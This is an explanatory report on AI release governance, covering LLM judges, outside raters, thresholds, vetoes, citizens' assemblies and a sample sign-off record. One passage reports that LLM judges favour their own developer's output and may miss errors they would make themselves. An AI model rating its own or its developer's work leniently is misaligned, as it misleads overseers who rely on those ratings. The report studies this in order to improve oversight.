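Suppose the judge labels 4% of all 12,000 replies unsafe. In a random sample of 1,000 of those replies, human raters label 5% unsafe and the judge labels 3.8% unsafe. The corrected share is 4 + (5 − 3.8) = 5.2%. This corrects the overall share but doesn't show which replies the judge got wrong. To estimate what group C finds unsafe, the company would need group C's own ratings of a sample of replies.

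### Developers that use their own models as judges

Validation matters even more when a developer's own model is the judge, as GPT-4.1 is on OpenAI's HealthBench. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research, based on its own models' ratings.

A developer may use its own models as raters because it can't easily show confidential research to hundreds of outsiders, and because the models can read far more of it than its staff have time for. But Im cites earlier research in which LLM judges favoured their own output. Im's judges and agents all came from OpenAI, so this bias could explain some of the judges' leniency, although the experiment can't separate it from other causes. A model may also miss a mistake in someone else's work for the same reason that it would make the mistake itself.

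Changing the judge can also move an index tracked over time, even when the AI's share of the work stays the same. Suppose a company's AI leads 100 of 1,000 research tasks. The judge correctly counts 90 of these and wrongly counts 10% of the other 900, so the index is 18%. If the next version of the judge still counts the same 90 but wrongly counts 15% of the other 900, the index rises to 22.5%. Outsiders can't guess which direction of error would suit the company, since a high figure may impress investors and alarm regulators.

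A developer can deal with much of this by having each new judge re-rate a fixed set of old tasks, to show how much of a rise comes from the change of judge. Where confidentiality allows, it can use another company's model as a second judge. It can also have people outside the research team, ideally including a third-party evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. The developer can then publish how often their ratings differed from the model's and in which direction.

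## Giving outside judgements weight in the release decision

A developer can ignore a human panel as easily as it can ignore outsiders who re-rate a sample of its results and publish every disagreement. Suppose our imaginary company recruits its raters carefully, fixes its rule in advance and learns that most members of group C find the assistant's jokes about their religion demeaning. Recruiting a better panel won't help group C if the three executives can read this and still release the assistant unchanged.

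A company or a law can give outside judges influence over a release in several ways. From weakest to strongest, it can let them publish advice, receive a written answer, set a threshold in advance, delay the release, or veto it. The judges' mistakes also become more harmful as their power grows.

### From advice to a veto

Published advice costs almost nothing and leaves legal responsibility with the company. It works mainly by embarrassing the company, so it depends on journalists, customers or regulators paying attention. If the company decides what to publish, it can commission several panels and release only the most favourable findings. But publishing everything could give attackers a list of requests that produced dangerous replies.

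If the executive who approves the assistant had to answer the judges in writing, the judges would at least learn what happened to their work. The executive would accept or reject each finding, give a reason and set a date for any change. Jillian Youngblood directs Civic Genius, a non-profit that runs public assemblies. In HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), she complains that people who attend ordinary public meetings get no feedback on whether they made a difference.

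This might add a few days to a release. If it fails, the likely reason is that the executive writes a page of vague assurances, partly because lawyers will worry that a frank answer ("we knew about this and accepted it") could turn up in court. Requiring the executive to cite specific test results would make it harder to be vague. Details that might help attackers could go in a confidential annex for a third-party evaluator.

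With a threshold, the judges set a limit before anyone tests the system. Residents of Snohomish County, Washington, tried to agree on one in spring 2026, when they met to advise the county on its own use of AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an audited error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. If an auditor checks 100 cases from a tool that gets 10% of cases wrong, the tool has about a 96% chance of passing with a 15% limit and about a 6% chance with a 5% limit.

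People can set a threshold without seeing confidential results, and it needn't slow down a release. But a threshold covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure, and an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. A threshold also constrains a company less if the company can change it when a model gets close, as OpenAI can with its own.

Letting outsiders delay a release gives them time to ask for more tests. But we supposed earlier that the assistant's medical advice would save 50 lives a year, so a 30-day delay would lead to about four deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it had more than about a 4% chance of preventing a fault that would kill 100 people. A competitor with a friend among the judges could also use the delay to catch up. A sensible rule would allow only one delay per release and require a specific reason for it.

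Giving an outside body a veto raises the most difficult questions about responsibility. The body could block a useful product without answering for the consequences, or it could approve a dangerous one, and the company would then cite the approval in its defence. A veto also creates the strongest incentive to capture the body, either for a developer that chooses and pays the members or for a well-organised group that fills the seats.

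Wrongful vetoes add up quickly when several bodies can each block a release. If five bodies each wrongly block 10% of sound releases, and they err independently, together they will block 41% of them. If each body also catches half of the dangerous releases, the five will stop 97% of those. This may be a good trade for a system that could help start an epidemic.

### What public input has changed

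In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write rules for a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between replies. Anthropic acknowledged that it had an outsized role in selecting its models' values because it wrote this list itself.

In the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match by race because they depended on the survey company's demographic data. They also screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, after pilots without this filter produced poor data.

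Participants voted on one another's proposed principles and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the organisers reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ideas they considered irrelevant. For example, the organisers rejected the idea that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to do so.

To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. It then scored each statement:

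group-aware consensus = share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. Suppose one of the two groups has 65% of the participants. If 95% of that group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, about 79% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 and fails. The method therefore protects dissenters better than a simple majority vote would. This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process involves a kind of majority rule.

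But the protected groups are voting blocs, and a religious minority may not form one. Suppose 20% of group C and 95% of everyone else support a principle that allows jokes about religion. If group C's members are spread evenly across the two blocs, 87.5% of each bloc agrees. The principle scores 0.77 and passes, although 80% of group C rejected it.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and did equally well in language and maths. Human raters seem to have slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's principles on harmlessness, by a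 margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This result is hard to interpret because the paper calls the same scores "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

Both models were experimental. Anthropic later said that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The research therefore affected a product, but only slightly, given that the public's constitution contained 95 ideas. Anthropic has since published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its models to have, and the company still decides whether to keep any principle the public proposed.

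OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise for the company's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person saw five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four replies to each and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

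Researchers and language models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set aside the rest, and the company didn't check the final proposals with participants. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority in the Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

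### Forums and assemblies

Those two exercises collected individual reactions, but others have given people time to learn and discuss the issues. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in an online forum organised by Stanford University with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final action.

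Neither the Stanford account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names a product that any of the companies changed or held back as a result. Meta and Stanford held another forum that month on AI wearables, such as smart glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared its participants with a control group, which should help separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news.

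Citizens' assemblies are smaller groups, chosen partly by lottery, that meet for several days and write recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is unusually clear about who joined one in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 took part after a weighted draw. People with a university education made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the assembly.

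The draw corrected the excess of graduates, but it couldn't correct for any other differences between the 2.5% of people who volunteered and the rest. The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term funding for research, and addressed them to politicians and society in general.

The Snohomish County assembly came closer to a decision about particular systems. The organisers sent letters to thousands of residents, chose a demographically representative group from those who replied, paid each member $500 and provided childcare. KNKX counted 29 members, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40. In January, HeraldNet had expected about 40, so that may be the planned size.

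The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals over three weekends. When members saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that suggests questions to 911 operators, one asked why they were there at all. The county council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Council members have said they will consider making the recommendations law, but they don't have to.

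More assemblies may follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), an opinion piece, describes plans for a random and representative group of Californians to discuss AI's economic effects in June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation for a permanent one in the United Kingdom.

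None of the completed exercises asked participants to decide whether a company should release a particular model. Participants considered how models should behave, what they wanted from a type of product, or how governments should use and regulate AI. Even Snohomish County's proposed error limit would apply to a customer, not a developer. This matters because a company can adopt every rule the public wants and then release a model that often breaks those rules. To influence a release, the public also needs a say in how often a model may break them.

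### Evaluation led by communities

In most of these exercises, the organisers chose the questions. Community-led evaluation is meant to give affected people control over the questions as well. In *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose starting with three questions. Who is close enough to a harm to recognise it early? Who is believed when they report it? When do those people get the chance to change or pause the system?

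Measure, an organisation that Styles founded, tried this approach with the city of Austin, Texas. About 409 residents attended five meetings in 2025 and 2026 to help define what oversight and accountability should mean. The organisers turned the residents' contributions into public briefs. Styles and colleagues say these briefs directly informed recommendations for the city's AI policy, but they don't identify a system that the city stopped or changed as a result.

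Measure is now testing the method with 13 community organisations. Each team develops a project using software with built-in generative AI. The AI drafts material such as a problem statement, and the team checks it for stereotypes, missing voices and invented facts before using it. If the AI described group C only as victims of discrimination, the team could correct this before it influenced their survey questions.

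Styles and colleagues describe the method as unproven and the results as incomplete. Measure is also testing its own idea, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Researchers could give the same drafts to community teams and ordinary reviewers, then count the real problems each group finds and the false alarms it raises.

A standing advisory council is another option. At a 2024 workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested councils of affected groups, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). She cited a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When advocates asked why the audits didn't cover disability, they were told it would be too hard to measure.

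A council that included disabled people could have objected before the city settled on its measures, although it would have needed some power to insist. A standing council can also remember what a company promised last time, which a newly recruited panel can't. But members who gain this experience may also grow too close to the company. Fixed terms help if someone other than the company decides who is reappointed.

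### Token and extractive participation

Participation is token if it can't change anything. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the National Academies workshop that organisers of participatory projects rarely empower community members to contribute meaningfully to the design of AI measurements. In Snohomish County, the tools were in use before the assembly met. One member, Jessica Rhodes, told KNKX that the facilitators had been "very dismissive" of environmental concerns.

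Companies can also benefit from consultation that changes very little. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that acting on public concerns would align AI with society's expectations, ease anxiety and boost adoption. That may well be true, but a company that mainly wants adoption has little reason to ask whether it should release a system, since the answer could be no.

Participation is extractive if people give their time and describe painful experiences while someone else gets most of the benefit. New America counts more than 1,000 hours of work in Snohomish County. If 29 members did all of it, they averaged more than 34 hours each, and the $500 fee came to less than $15 an hour. The members may have valued the chance to influence their local government, but a large AI company would have less excuse for paying so little.

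Styles and colleagues propose conditions that would give participants real influence. Developers should involve affected people while defining the problem, before they train a model. Concerns should have a set route to someone who can pause or redirect deployment. Developers should agree on triggers for action, based on unusual test results and harms that communities report. They should also release systems in stages, with fixed times for questioning them. Givens also wants more transparency about policies and practices, so that communities can respond.

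The triggers seem particularly useful because people don't have to persuade a sceptical executive each time. The company could agree, for example, to pause its joke feature if 20 members of group C report serious harm in one month. An organised campaign could easily produce 20 false reports, so a third-party evaluator should check the reports within a couple of days and restart the feature if they prove unfounded.

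### The case for one accountable decision-maker

Severe hazards are the hardest case for public participation. To judge whether the assistant could help someone make a pathogen, a panel would have to see the dangerous replies. If each of 40 members has a 1% chance of leaking them, there is a 33% chance that at least one will, compared with 3% for three executives. Most people also couldn't assess the replies, and it can be hard to tell who in a large group was responsible for a bad decision.

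The public-input exercises give this argument some support. Huang and colleagues had trouble collecting usable answers from people unfamiliar with generative AI. OpenAI's reviewers weighed participants' preferences against risks that weren't visible in the data, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. But OpenAI had asked people to judge individual replies, so the missing risks reflect the study's design more than the public's ability to consider them. Participants in Snohomish County and Switzerland heard from experts or spent a day learning before they made proposals.

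Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is attracted to assemblies but asks which AI decisions suit them. Setting a limit on risk in advance seems to be a suitable one. Secrecy and the need for technical skill are good reasons not to let 40 randomly chosen people vote on laboratory instructions, but much weaker reasons to let a company decide how much risk everyone should bear.

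An assembly could set the acceptable yearly risk of an epidemic without seeing any dangerous replies. Specialists with security clearance would then estimate the assistant's risk, and one officer would certify that it was below the limit and answer for the decision. The assembly should also decide what happens if the specialists can't tell whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because otherwise the officer can choose the more convenient estimate.

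Medicine already includes laypeople in some confidential and technical decisions. The US Common Rule, a federal regulation on research with human participants, requires a research ethics board to have at least five members. At least one must be a non-scientist, and at least one must have no other connection to the institution, though the same person can fill both roles. If the board rejects a study that the rule covers, the institution's officials can't approve it, so outsiders share in a veto. The researchers remain responsible for how they run an approved study. The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, which can include patient or consumer representatives, have less power because the agency doesn't have to follow their advice.

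A seat on a board doesn't guarantee influence. On a five-person ethics board that decides by majority, the scientists can outvote a single lay member every time. Patients at OMERACT, the rheumatology conference, changed what trials measured, but not whether a regulator approved a drug. These examples show that outsiders can take part in such decisions, but not that approvals become safer when they do.

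Our imaginary company could reasonably give outsiders different powers for different harms. A publicly agreed threshold would apply to pathogens, and group C's delegates could delay the joke feature without delaying the whole assistant. The executives would have to answer every finding in writing.

### A sample sign-off record

The company should keep a separate record for each safety question, because the judges and their powers differ from question to question. The invented record below covers jokes about group C's religion and uses the company's earlier rule for them, which combines a population-weighted majority with a threshold of 17 out of 25 raters from group C. The 3,000 ratings would cost about $1,350 at DIVE's rate.

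| Entry | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Question | May the assistant write jokes about group C's religion when the company releases it to all adults in the country? |
| Who judged | For each of 40 jokes, 25 raters from each of groups A, B and C. Five delegates, four chosen by group C's religious councils and one by an association of its less observant members, then reviewed the results. |
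| Limit set in advance | At most 2 of the 40 jokes may be unsafe. The delegates agreed to this limit before the test. |
| Results by group | On average, 15% of group A, 26% of group B and 44% of group C called a joke unsafe (20% when weighted by population). Nine jokes were unsafe under the group C test, and one of these also failed the population test. |
| Dissent | Three delegates want the assistant to refuse all such jokes. Two disagree, because members of the religion tell these jokes themselves. |
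| Approver's answer | The chief executive accepts the finding and releases the assistant with this feature switched off. She rejects a permanent ban because 31 of the 40 jokes passed. The safety team will revise the feature and test 40 new jokes within three months. |
| Trigger for review | The feature stays off until it passes the new test, and the delegates may then delay it once, for up to 30 days, with a written reason. After launch, 20 reports of serious harm from group C in one month will pause it while a third-party evaluator checks them. Any major update to the model requires a new test. |
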